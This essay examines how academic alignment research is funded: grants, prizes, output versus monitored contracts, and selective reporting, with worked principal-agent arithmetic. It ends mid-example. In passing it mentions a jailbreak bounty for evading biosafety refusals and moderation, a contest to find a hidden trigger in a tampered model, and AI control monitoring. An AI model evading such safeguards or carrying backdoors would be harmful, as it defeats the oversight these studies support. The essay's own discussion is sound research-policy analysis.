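# Funding external academic alignment research: contracts, selective reporting and independence from AI developers

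## Who pays academics for alignment research, and under what kinds of agreement

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Developers here are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build frontier AI models. They do most of the safety research on the largest models themselves. University researchers do some of the rest, with money from a developer, a government, a philanthropic foundation, or a fund that pools money from several of these. The sponsor (whoever supplies the money, directly or through a fund) and the university must agree on what the sponsor gets in return. Their agreement affects how carefully the researchers work, which results they publish, and how much readers should trust a study of a company's model that the company paid for.

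The work ranges well beyond computer science. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes two university projects. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope will let developers predict and steer what training produces.

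### Why sponsors go outside

In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to outside alignment research, although developers have the large advantage of unreleased models and the computers to run them. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why. OpenAI considers itself well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but it wrote that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any one company's plans. It also wanted research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models grow more capable.

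The company is explaining its own grant, but the argument seems sound. Researchers inside one firm share tools, models and assumptions, so when an assumption is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake. A complexity theorist who never held the assumption may notice the error.

Governments and philanthropies also fund this research because the market undersupplies it. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues for charitable funding on the grounds that companies have weaker commercial incentives to do basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are diffuse or slow to arrive. A government may also want to use the results itself. UK AISI's *Grants* tells applicants that their work could inform the institute's model testing and policy advice.

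Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, which gives the public a reason to believe them beyond the developer's word. The developer's own staff cannot provide that, although they can test a model as hard as any outsider, and often harder because they see more of it. OpenAI's February statement does not list outside checking among the reasons for the grant, but the company had given it as a reason for buying outside evaluations three months earlier. It wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such assessments help to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. Mace AI (2026), a company that pays for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, likewise values the university as a place to develop methods that others can inspect and verify.

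Independence matters more for testing models than for developing ideas. Anyone competent can check a proof about a training algorithm, and it is equally good whoever paid for it. But the value of a report that a model passed a safety test depends largely on how much readers trust the people who ran the test and decided what to publish.

### The main sources of money

Developers pay outside researchers through fellowships, grants and computing credits. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) covers the fellowships that OpenAI and Anthropic run. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a newer and larger funder. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* put the grants the foundation was finalising at more than $130 million, spread across four areas, one of which is model safety. Britain offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project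 through UK AISI's Challenge Fund. Canada and Germany have put C$300 million into LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The philanthropy Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend roughly $40 million through its *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. UK AISI's Alignment Project pools money from several kinds of funder and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI's February grant supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. Developers also pool money in the AI Safety Fund of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum; a listing by the grants aggregator Granted AI records rounds in November 2024 and December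 2025. None of these totals is for universities alone.

### Forms of agreement

The university, rather than the researcher, usually signs the funding agreement, and it and the sponsor choose among a handful of legal forms. Countries and institutions use the names of these forms differently, so an agreement's terms matter more than its title.

The recipient of an unrestricted gift owes the sponsor nothing specific in return. The sponsor chooses the recipient but has little say after that, and cannot demand a deliverable, a particular method or rights over the findings. The OpenAI Foundation uses the term this way for the $50 million it is giving to 163 community non-profits, which are not research bodies and are free to use any AI tool or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). A gift protects the researcher well but leaves the sponsor with hardly any protection if the lab does poor work, because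 the lab has broken no promise.

A grant with conditions pays for a project that the researchers have proposed, and the sponsor can demand evidence that they are carrying it out. UK AISI's Challenge Fund is one of the stricter examples. UK AISI says it pays monthly in arrears, after the team submits its milestone reports, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. Recipients must also report against financial and non-financial measures and attend regular progress meetings. Under these terms, a funder can stop paying when work stalls, so in practice the grant is close to a contract.

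Under a sponsored-research contract, the university sells the sponsor a defined piece of research. A statement of work fixes the tasks, deliverables and dates, and the sponsor can treat a missed deliverable as a breach. Sponsors also use contracts to obtain terms that are hard to attach to a gift, such as a licence to inventions, confidentiality for material they lend to the team, or a period in which to read a paper before the researchers submit it. Some sponsors ask for the right to stop publication, which is a far larger demand than the right to read first, though one clause can contain both.

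The funder of a prize pays whoever meets an announced criterion, after they have met it. The funder can demand nothing from entrants beforehand and has little need to know how the winner worked. Entrants who fail bear their own costs. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to two schemes of roughly this kind: the SafeBench competition of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and a UK AISI bounty programme for new ways of evaluating models.

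The last form is payment in kind, through computing credits or access to a model. Thinking Machines Lab, itself a developer, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Many sponsors mix credits with cash. OpenAI is giving 14 policy-research projects a combined $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for its own models (The Korea Times, *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research*, 2026).

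Credits presumably cost the sponsoring company less than their face value. They also give it more control over the researcher than cash does, because they can be spent only on the company's product and under its terms of use. Some experiments require access to a model before its release or without its safeguards, which only the company that built it can provide.

### Principal and agent

Economists would describe all of these as relationships between a principal, who pays for a task, and an agent, who carries it out and knows more about it than the principal does. Here the agent is the researcher, or the university acting on the researcher's behalf, not an AI system. The principal may be unable to observe two things.

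Hidden action is conduct that the principal, here the sponsor, cannot observe. Suppose a sponsor pays an academic lab to search for inputs that bypass a model's safety training, and the lab reports finding none. The sponsor cannot tell from the report whether two doctoral students searched for six months or two weeks.

Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. Suppose the same lab builds a monitor to catch a model deceiving its users, and tries it on several models. The monitor works on some and misses the deception on others, but the lab writes up only the successes. The researchers did the work they were paid for, but the sponsor does not know about the failures.

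Fixing one problem can leave the other unsolved or make it worse. Records of hours worked would show that the search lasted only a fortnight, but not which models the monitor failed on. A bonus for a working monitor would probably make the students try harder, but it would also give them more reason to omit the failures.

The textbook account usually assumes that the principal wants to know the truth. That assumption is fair for a foundation with nothing to sell, but less safe for a developer that pays for a test of its own model, because the developer gains from one answer and loses from the other. The people who will rely on the result, such as regulators and customers, are not parties to the agreement. Like any sponsor, they need to know whether the researcher did the work and reported it fully, but they also need to know whether the sponsor could have distorted the result.

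### Five powers that make up independence

Researchers can be independent of their sponsor in some parts of a study but not in others. At least five separate powers can be divided between them: choosing the question, designing the study, obtaining access to the model, deciding on publication, and deciding on the next grant.

Sponsors nearly always keep some control over what is studied. To be in scope for the Alignment Project, work has to address one of the two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or designing systems that do not try. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. Two of the areas with daggers were conceptual work about the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to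 aligning superintelligent systems. OpenAI says outsiders are best placed to do work close to this, so one large funder praised such work while another discouraged applications for it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. A company can also shift a field without altering anyone's results by funding researchers whose methods already favour the company, an effect known as industrial selection.

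Research design is easier to leave to the researchers, though funders often influence it before anyone signs an agreement. Shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund revise their full proposal with a member of the institute's staff, typically over two weeks. This probably improves the proposals, but it also means the method is no longer entirely the applicants' own.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own suite of software tasks, but OpenAI controlled access to the model and had a say over publication (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR a good deal of access, including to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so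 readers can take it into account when they weigh the findings.

Access can turn out narrower than the sponsor first suggested. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted staff from METR and three other outside organisations to its labs as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and model checkpoints among the things they may receive, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards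 for such evaluations exist yet. None of the four organisations is a university, but a university lab would also have to ask OpenAI for these materials.

A sponsor can also leave publication decisions to the researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the participating teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. OpenAI did, however, choose which field to fund.

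A funder's power over the next grant is the hardest to see, because it need not appear in any clause about the research. Mace AI funds its doctoral student for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option for renewal. This term does not restrict what the student writes, but a doctorate takes several years, and the student knows that the funder decides whether to pay for the second. Public funding does not remove this problem. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project. UK AISI now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants.

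Philanthropic money may come to depend on the developers as well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. If he is roughly right, a researcher who turns down developers' money today could still end up with a foundation grant that depends on what those companies are worth.

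## Paying for outputs

Under an output contract, the sponsor pays for a delivered result, such as a proof, a dataset, a paper or a confirmed flaw, and lets the researcher decide how to achieve it. Prizes and bounties are the purest examples. A sponsored-research contract works in much the same way if the sponsor withholds money until it accepts the deliverables.

### Writing the contract

An output contract needs a definition of the deliverable, a test for accepting it and a payment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered a bounty in April for defeating the model's biological safeguards, covered all three in a few lines. The deliverable was a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets past the model's refusals on a whole class of questions. The prompt had to obtain answers to five set biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering the moderation system.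 The first entrant to succeed would receive $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme that also covers GPT-5.6.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of training a model to answer honestly when it knows the answer, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the terms in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal passed if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, a clearer test than most research questions allow. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a new counterexample, which later entrants also had to handle. ARC warned that it would award prizes at its own discretion and that the rules were not fully precise.

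Discretion over what to pay for lets a sponsor reward good work that the terms did not anticipate and reject bad work that technically meets them. It also weakens the incentive, because researchers who are unsure what will qualify have less reason to spend a year on the work. This probably matters little in a contest that takes entrants a few weeks, but a lot in a contract that has to cover a laboratory's salaries.

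### The price of effort that the sponsor cannot see

Suppose a sponsor wants a monitor that catches a model deceiving its users, and offers a university researcher a bonus, b, if her monitor passes an agreed test. Doing the job properly costs her £60,000 in time and resources, and gives her a 0.5 chance of a monitor that works and passes. If she shirks, perhaps by quickly tweaking an existing tool, she spends nothing and still has a 0.2 chance. The sponsor sees only whether the monitor passes. Pay cannot be negative, so she receives b for a pass and nothing for a failure. She cares about her average pay and not about the risk.

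Working is then worth 0.5b − £60,000 to her, and shirking is worth 0.2b. She will work only if the first is at least as large as the second:

0.5b − £60,000 ≥ 0.2b
(0.5 − 0.2)b ≥ £60,000
b ≥ £200,000

With a bonus of £200,000, her expected pay is £100,000 for work that costs £60,000. The extra £40,000 is rent, which she earns because the sponsor cannot observe her effort. A sponsor that could observe it would pay £60,000 plus the cost of monitoring.

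For any project, let c be the cost of real effort, p the chance of an accepted result with effort, and q the chance without it. The smallest bonus that induces work is c/(p − q), and the researcher collects it with probability p, so:

rent = pc/(p − q) − c = qc/(p − q)

This rent equals what she could expect to earn by shirking under the same bonus (0.2 × £200,000 in the example), because the sponsor has to match that amount to make working worthwhile for her. The rent therefore depends heavily on how well the acceptance test screens out lazy work. If lazy work passed only 5% of the time, the bonus would fall to about £133,000 and the rent to less than £7,000. If it passed 40% of the time, the bonus would rise to £600,000 and the rent to £240,000.

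In theory the sponsor could remove the rent by charging the university for a fail. Paying £160,000 for a pass and charging £40,000 for a fail would keep the gap at £200,000 and lower expected pay to £60,000. But honest work fails half the time in this example, and a university seems very unlikely to agree to owe money whenever an experiment gives a null result.

A more realistic worry is that the researcher cannot afford to work for a year on the chance of a bonus. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests paying part of the money up front and part on success. That solves the cash problem, but it costs the sponsor more in the example. The researcher keeps the £60,000 advance whether or not she works, so the bonus has to stay at £200,000 and her expected pay rises to £160,000. The sponsor could reduce the bonus only if it monitored how she used the advance.

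The rent also leads sponsors to turn down worthwhile projects. Real effort raises the chance of a working monitor from 0.2 to 0.5. If the sponsor could see effort and pay for it directly, spending the £60,000 would make sense whenever a working monitor was worth at least £200,000 to it. When effort is hidden, the sponsor must spend £100,000 on average, so unless a working monitor is worth at least about £333,000, it does better to offer no bonus and accept the 0.2 chance.

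### Dressing up a null result

The example so far assumes that the researcher can't make a failed monitor look like a success. Now suppose the researcher can do so for £30,000, for instance by repeating the tests until one comes out well or dropping the cases the monitor misses. A null result disguised this way passes the acceptance test 40% of the time.

At a bonus of £200,000, dressing up a null is worth 0.4 × £200,000 − £30,000 = £50,000 to her, so she will do it whenever she has one. She has a null half the time if she works, and 80% of the time if she shirks, so the option is worth more to her when she shirks:

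Working: 0.5 × £200,000 + 0.5 × £50,000 − £60,000 = £65,000
Shirking: 0.2 × £200,000 + 0.8 × £50,000 = £80,000

She now shirks, and the sponsor would struggle to notice. The sponsor expected honest work to pass half the time, and shirking and then making failed monitors look successful passes 52% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4). But about three in five of the monitors the sponsor pays for do not work.

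To get real effort back, the sponsor has to raise the bonus. If she works, she now passes with probability 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) and spends £75,000 on average, which is £60,000 on the work and half of £30,000 on dressing up. If she shirks, she passes with probability 0.52 and spends £24,000 on average. She works only if:

0.7b − £75,000 ≥ 0.52b − £24,000
0.18b ≥ £51,000
b ≥ £283,333

Expected pay is then 0.7 × £283,333, or about £198,000, almost double the original £100,000. The sponsor now pays for 70% of projects, but still only 50% produce a genuine positive result. The other 20% are null results presented as positive, so 29% of the positives it pays for are false.

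| Contract | Researcher's expected gain if she works | Researcher's expected gain if she shirks | Share of paid positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 bonus, no dressing up | £40,000 | £40,000 | 0% |
| £200,000 bonus, dressing up possible | £65,000 | £80,000 | 62% (she shirks) |
| £283,333 bonus, dressing up possible | £123,333 | £123,333 | 29% (she works) |

Where the two gains are equal, the table assumes that she works.

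Raising the bonus also makes it more profitable to dress up null results, so it can never remove the false positives, but a better acceptance test can. If only 15% of dressed-up nulls passed, she would gain nothing by spending £30,000 on one at the original bonus, and the original contract would work again. The sponsor could spend up to £98,000 per project on such a test and still come out ahead, even without counting the harm a false result might do.

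*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) gives a general rule for comparing tests when pay cannot be negative and the worker does not mind risk. A test and a set of payments together determine the worker's average reward for each true outcome. One test is at least as cheap as another for every possible job if and only if it can reproduce every pattern of average rewards that the other allows. Suppose a test passes 40% of failed monitors. Whatever the payments, the researcher then earns on average at least 40% as much for a failed monitor as for a working one. To make those average rewards differ by £200,000, the sponsor would have to pay £333,000 for a pass. The bonus in the example is lower only because dressing up a failed monitor costs the researcher something.

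### What the bonus leaves out

The researcher in the example has one task, but most research jobs have several. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to shift time from curiosity, creative thinking and writing to the basic skills that the tests covered.

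In the starkest version of the result, a worker will do a certain amount for a fixed wage, because people like their work up to a point, and will divide that effort however the employer asks. Attention to one task leaves less for the others. If the employer offers even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker moves all her effort there. So if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the whole job is worthless without it, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

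In less extreme cases, where the worker still puts some effort into both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay for the measured one, here called α:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which effort on each task raises the cost of extra effort on that same task. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the second term in the numerator subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces. If that work is valuable enough, α can fall to zero or below. When progress on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer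 should pay a higher rate.

Much of what sponsors want from alignment research is hard to measure, so paying for measurable outputs can draw even diligent, honest researchers away from it. A researcher whose pay depends on a benchmark score will tune her method to that benchmark and have less time to test it on other models. If the sponsor counts papers, she has a reason to split one finding across three of them and skip the replication that would make it more reliable. A bounty for each flaw favours people who collect variants of an easy flaw over those who spend months on a rare and dangerous one or try to explain why a flaw occurs.

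Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, which is to split the job into two posts, one with strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure and one with weak or no incentives for the rest. An alignment sponsor could pay outside testers a bounty for finding flaws, and pay a university group a salary to work out which flaws matter. This seems promising where the tasks separate cleanly, but often the person who found a flaw is best placed to explain it.

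Their model can also cover dressing up. They explain in a footnote that if workers can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the employer should weigh that loss against the extra genuine work when it sets the incentive. The sponsor in the worked example cannot compromise this way, because effort there is all or nothing and any bonus below £283,333 produces none.

### Paying for a search that finds nothing

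The most welcome result of a safety test is often that competent people searched hard for dangerous behaviour and found none. This result is very difficult to pay for, because finding no failure may mean either that the model is safe or that the search was weak.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and that a thorough search would find the flaw 80% of the time and a cursory search 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the flaw falls from 50% to about 17% if the search was thorough, but only to about 47% if it was cursory.

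A bonus for a clean report would make this worse, because the thorough search comes back clean 60% of the time and the cursory one 95% of the time. The bonus would reward the researcher for searching less carefully. In the notation of the rent formula, p is now smaller than q, so no bonus, however large, will induce her to search thoroughly.

Paying only for flaws restores the incentive to search, but a researcher who suspects that the model is safe has little reason to start. If nobody claims the reward, the sponsor cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or the reward was too small to attract skilled researchers. Entrants to OpenAI's bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their findings, so the public depends on OpenAI to learn whether anyone has succeeded.

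A sponsor can measure how well a team searches for flaws by planting some. Delaney describes a $50,000 competition in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked entrants to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. If a team finds nine of ten planted flaws, its report that it found no others deserves more weight. However, natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and a team whose pay depends on finding planted flaws will look for that kind. A sponsor that doesn't plant flaws has to examine how the team searched.

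### Where output pay works well

Despite these problems, paying for outputs has advantages. The sponsor does not need to know which method will succeed or who is most likely to find it, and the researcher can change course without asking anyone. The sponsor also has little to supervise, because it only has to judge the final result. Delaney thinks prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to verify, and gives mathematical proof as an example of something far easier to check than to discover.

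Paying for outputs works especially well for formal proofs, which are written in a language precise enough for a computer program to check each step. Lazy work almost never passes, and presenting a failed proof more favourably does not help. If q is zero, the rent is also zero. In the worked example, a bonus of £120,000, which the researcher would earn half the time, would then exactly cover her £60,000 on average. But the program cannot judge whether the theorem's assumptions describe any real AI system, so the sponsor has to consider that carefully when it chooses the theorem.

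Delaney is much less hopeful about alignment as a whole, and doubts that anyone can specify even a narrow part of the solution in enough detail for a technical prize. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, falls in between. A sponsor could set a minimum reliability at which a weak model must flag a strong model's malicious actions, and a limit on computing power. Delaney also warns that prizes lead rival teams to keep early results and failures to themselves, and so to repeat each other's work. A sponsor can reduce this by giving smaller prizes for partial results that entrants share.

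The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022–23, offered prizes of $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. The organisers took unusual care over their acceptance test. Entrants submitted at least 300 test examples, results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and a case for the task's importance (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Because entrants could see GPT-3's results, they might have picked examples that showed the effect only on those models, deliberately or not. The organisers therefore ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind too. They also had contractors check the answers, because a true-or-false quiz with the answers swapped would almost certainly have appeared to show the effect.

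The organisers awarded third prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions and paid out $55,000 from a pool of $250,000. No submission met the criteria for a higher prize. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tried the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, which had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. The winners' results were real for the models of the day, but a sponsor who hoped to learn how larger models would behave had bought less than it seemed. However, McKenzie and colleagues credit the tasks with helping researchers to discover the pattern of decline and recovery, which the organisers had not asked for in the contest terms.

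Under its looser rules, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This was less disappointing because ARC had also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem.

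The SafeBench competition for new safety benchmarks ended in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, a panel of judges divided $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences among eight of nearly 100 entries. One of the three $50,000 winners was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that UK AISI, US AISI and Anthropic were already using to test frontier models. The judges had therefore picked something useful, but they may also have rewarded work that would have happened anyway, because the Center for AI Safety accepted benchmarks released after the competition opened in March 2024.

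Contest sponsors pay far less per attempt than the worked example implies. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid an average of about $560 per submission, and ARC about $1,400 per proposal. Entrants presumably had other reasons to take part, and the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize became co-authors of the paper about it. A university laboratory could not cover its salaries at those rates, so an academic who enters such a contest usually does so on time that another funder has paid for.

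## Monitoring how the research is done

Under a monitored contract, the sponsor pays the researcher for conduct it can observe, such as following a protocol, logging experiments or submitting milestone reports. Her pay does not depend on what she finds. This suits a university laboratory, which has to pay its staff even when an experiment fails. It also suits a search for dangerous behaviour, where finding nothing may be the correct result.

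### What a sponsor can observe

If staff fill in their timesheets honestly, these show how long each person spent on the project but not what they did. Spending records are harder to fake because outside suppliers issue many of the bills. A large computing bill shows that the team ran something, though possibly for another project. Spending records reveal almost nothing about a theorist's work, because the main cost is her salary.

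A protocol written before the work starts can specify which models the team will test, how many attempts it will make and what counts as a failure. The sponsor can then compare the final report with the plan. But a team can follow a weak protocol exactly, or try the experiment privately first and write the protocol once it knows what to expect.

Experiment logs, which automatically record the settings and outcome of each run, are the records most likely to expose hidden results. Complete logs would include the models on which a lab's monitor failed, but the lab could still run the unflattering tests on an account the sponsor does not know about. Logs also take an expert a long time to read, because even in a healthy project many runs fail because of software bugs and other ordinary problems.

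On a regular call, a knowledgeable member of the sponsor's staff can ask why the team dropped an approach, and a researcher who has not done the work will probably struggle to answer. But researchers choose what to present on the call. Site visits are less useful than in a chemistry laboratory because much alignment research runs on rented computers elsewhere, though a visitor can still talk to junior staff without their supervisor present.

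### The price of an audit

In the worked example, doing the job properly costs the researcher £60,000. Suppose the sponsor replaces the bonus for a working monitor with a wage, w, which it pays whether or not the monitor works. The sponsor audits the researcher with probability m. Each audit costs the sponsor k and always detects shirking, and if she shirked, she gets nothing.

Working is then worth w − £60,000 to her. Shirking is worth (1 − m)w, because she keeps the wage only if no audit takes place. She works only if:

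w − £60,000 ≥ (1 − m)w
mw ≥ £60,000

The sponsor can meet this condition with frequent audits and a low wage, or with rarer audits and a higher one. If it pays the lowest wage that induces work, its expected total cost is:

£60,000/m + mk

This is lowest at m = √(£60,000/k). When k is below £60,000, the formula gives a probability above one, so the sponsor should audit every time.

If an audit costs £20,000, perhaps because an expert has to read the logs and rerun the main experiments, the sponsor should audit every time and pay a wage of £60,000, for a total of £80,000. The researcher earns no rent. If an audit costs £100,000, the sponsor should audit with a probability of about 0.77 and pay about £77,500. Its expected spending on audits is also about £77,500, so the total is about £155,000, and the researcher earns a rent of about £17,500. An audit could easily cost more than the research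 if the sponsor hired a second team to repeat the whole study.

Because the wage does not depend on the result, the researcher earns no more by making a null result look like a success. This removes one of the main problems with the bonus, though she may still want a success to help with her next paper or grant.

Real audits make mistakes. If an audit catches a shirker with probability d and wrongly fails an honest researcher with probability f, the condition becomes m(d − f)w ≥ £60,000. Suppose d is 0.8, f is 0.1, and the sponsor audits every time at £20,000. The wage must then rise to about £85,700, which an honest researcher receives 90% of the time, and the sponsor's expected total cost rises from £80,000 to about £97,000. A lazy researcher may pass a poor audit, so it creates rent just as a poor acceptance test does.

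The sponsor also has to carry out the audits it has threatened. If the threat works, every researcher does her job and the audits catch nobody, so the sponsor will be tempted to save money by skipping them. Researchers who expect that will shirk. A sponsor with many projects can make the threat more credible by hiring an outside auditor in advance to examine a fixed number of projects, chosen at random.

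Audits deter shirking only if the sponsor can withhold or recover the money. If the sponsor audits every time, it has to offer £60,000 on those terms, which brings the total cost to £80,000 with a £20,000 audit. A £20,000 advance that it cannot get back doesn't reduce the £60,000, so the total rises to £100,000. This is a good reason to pay in arrears, although the university then has to cover salaries until the money arrives.

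### The Alignment Project's terms

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project relies on regular supervision. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the terms for first-round applicants. Like the Challenge Fund, the fund pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and it adjusts the reporting to each project's length and value. Teams typically have a monthly call with a "research sponsor", a specialist assigned by the institute, who may also arrange meetings to review progress. Lab visits are not mandatory.

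The project can pay the salaries of staff who work on it directly, but only for time that a full audit trail supports. At the end, the team submits a final report on its outcomes, key findings and deliverables, along with any financial and impact assessments the fund requires. If the team cannot finish, the fund holds a formal review. It may then stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the team has valid reasons.

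These terms should catch a team that never starts, charges for staff who work elsewhere or spends the grant on something ineligible, such as lobbying. A specialist who speaks to the team every month has a fair chance of noticing that it is confused or has run out of ideas.

The terms do much less to prevent selective reporting. The team decides which findings are "key", so it can leave out the models on which its monitor failed unless the report template requires every experiment to be included. The calls do not solve this, because the specialist can hardly ask about a test that nobody has mentioned. The fund also cannot easily tell a team that is working hard from one that does just enough to meet its milestones.

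Much therefore depends on how the fund and the team write the milestones. A team can meet "Test the monitor on six models and report all six results" with a null result, because that milestone pays for how the research is done. If the milestone is "Demonstrate a monitor that detects deception", the monthly payments depend on a particular result, and the team is as tempted to make failures look better as it would be under an output contract.

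The researchers' institution owns any intellectual property the project produces, but the Alignment Project receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it and to license it to others. The licence could also help with monitoring, because the fund accepts code as a deliverable, and if a team hands over its code, the institute can rerun the experiments. That would be a better check than any call.

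The AI Security Institute sets publication limits case by case, depending on the project and the funding source, and tells applicants to clarify any requirements before they release results. It also says the funding agreement is typically not negotiable. A university therefore needs to ask about these limits before it accepts the grant, because it may have little opportunity to object afterwards.

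### Who keeps the value of the work

Ownership can also affect what a sponsor should monitor. Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, found that a principal who keeps the value left over after paying everyone else (the "residual claimant") does better to monitor the agent's input, such as effort. When the agent is the residual claimant, the principal does better to monitor output. A principal who can choose both what to monitor and who keeps the residual will monitor input and keep the residual.

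This result applies when a developer commissions a safety tool for its own products. The developer keeps most of the value, so it has a good reason to pay for the work and monitor how the researchers do it. If the university keeps the patent and sells licences, the result suggests monitoring what the project produces instead.

This finding is harder to apply to the Alignment Project. The researchers' institution owns the results, but the fund has a broad licence, the researchers gain reputation, and most of the benefit should go to people outside the agreement. There is no clear residual claimant, so the finding gives a public funder little guidance. The funder probably has to decide based on which of the two it can observe more reliably.

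### Working to please the monitor

A researcher whose funding depends on monthly reports will try to write reports that satisfy their reader. Some of this polishing is harmless, but it becomes harmful when she leaves out a puzzling result because it would take too long to explain, or describes a change of direction as if she had planned it all along.

The reader's views can also distort the reports. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a worker has some idea of what the principal believes and slants his report towards it. The principal can remove this incentive by making pay independent of the report, but the worker then makes the minimum effort.

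An alignment grant can create the same temptation. In the Alignment Project, as in the Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute's specialist helps refine the method before the award, so by the first monthly call the team has a good idea of what the specialist expects to work. The institute keeps the specialist off the panel that assesses full applications, to avoid "advocacy bias". A similar bias could arise after the award, because someone who helped design a project may not want to conclude that it was a mistake.

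Milestones also affect which questions researchers propose. A team that extends a benchmark to another model every month will always have progress to report, while a team that tries to prove a theorem about training may have nothing to show for nine months and then either succeed or give up. If both teams expect the funder to stop paying after a few bad reports, the theorists have a reason to propose benchmark work instead. The funder would then see only well-run projects, because the riskier ones would never be proposed.

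Monitoring can do harm even if the researcher works hard and reports everything truthfully. In the standard theory of hidden action, extra information about the agent never hurts the principal, a result Prat credits to Bengt Holmström (1979). Prat considers a different case, in which the agent is an expert who wants to look competent and the principal cannot reward good results by contract. Academics are often in a similar position, because their next grant depends on what funders think of them.

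In Prat's example, an expert is equally likely to be able or mediocre, and does not know which. She chooses between two actions, A and B. One of them is right, and each is right half the time. An able expert always recognises when A is right, but can only guess when B is right. A mediocre expert always guesses.

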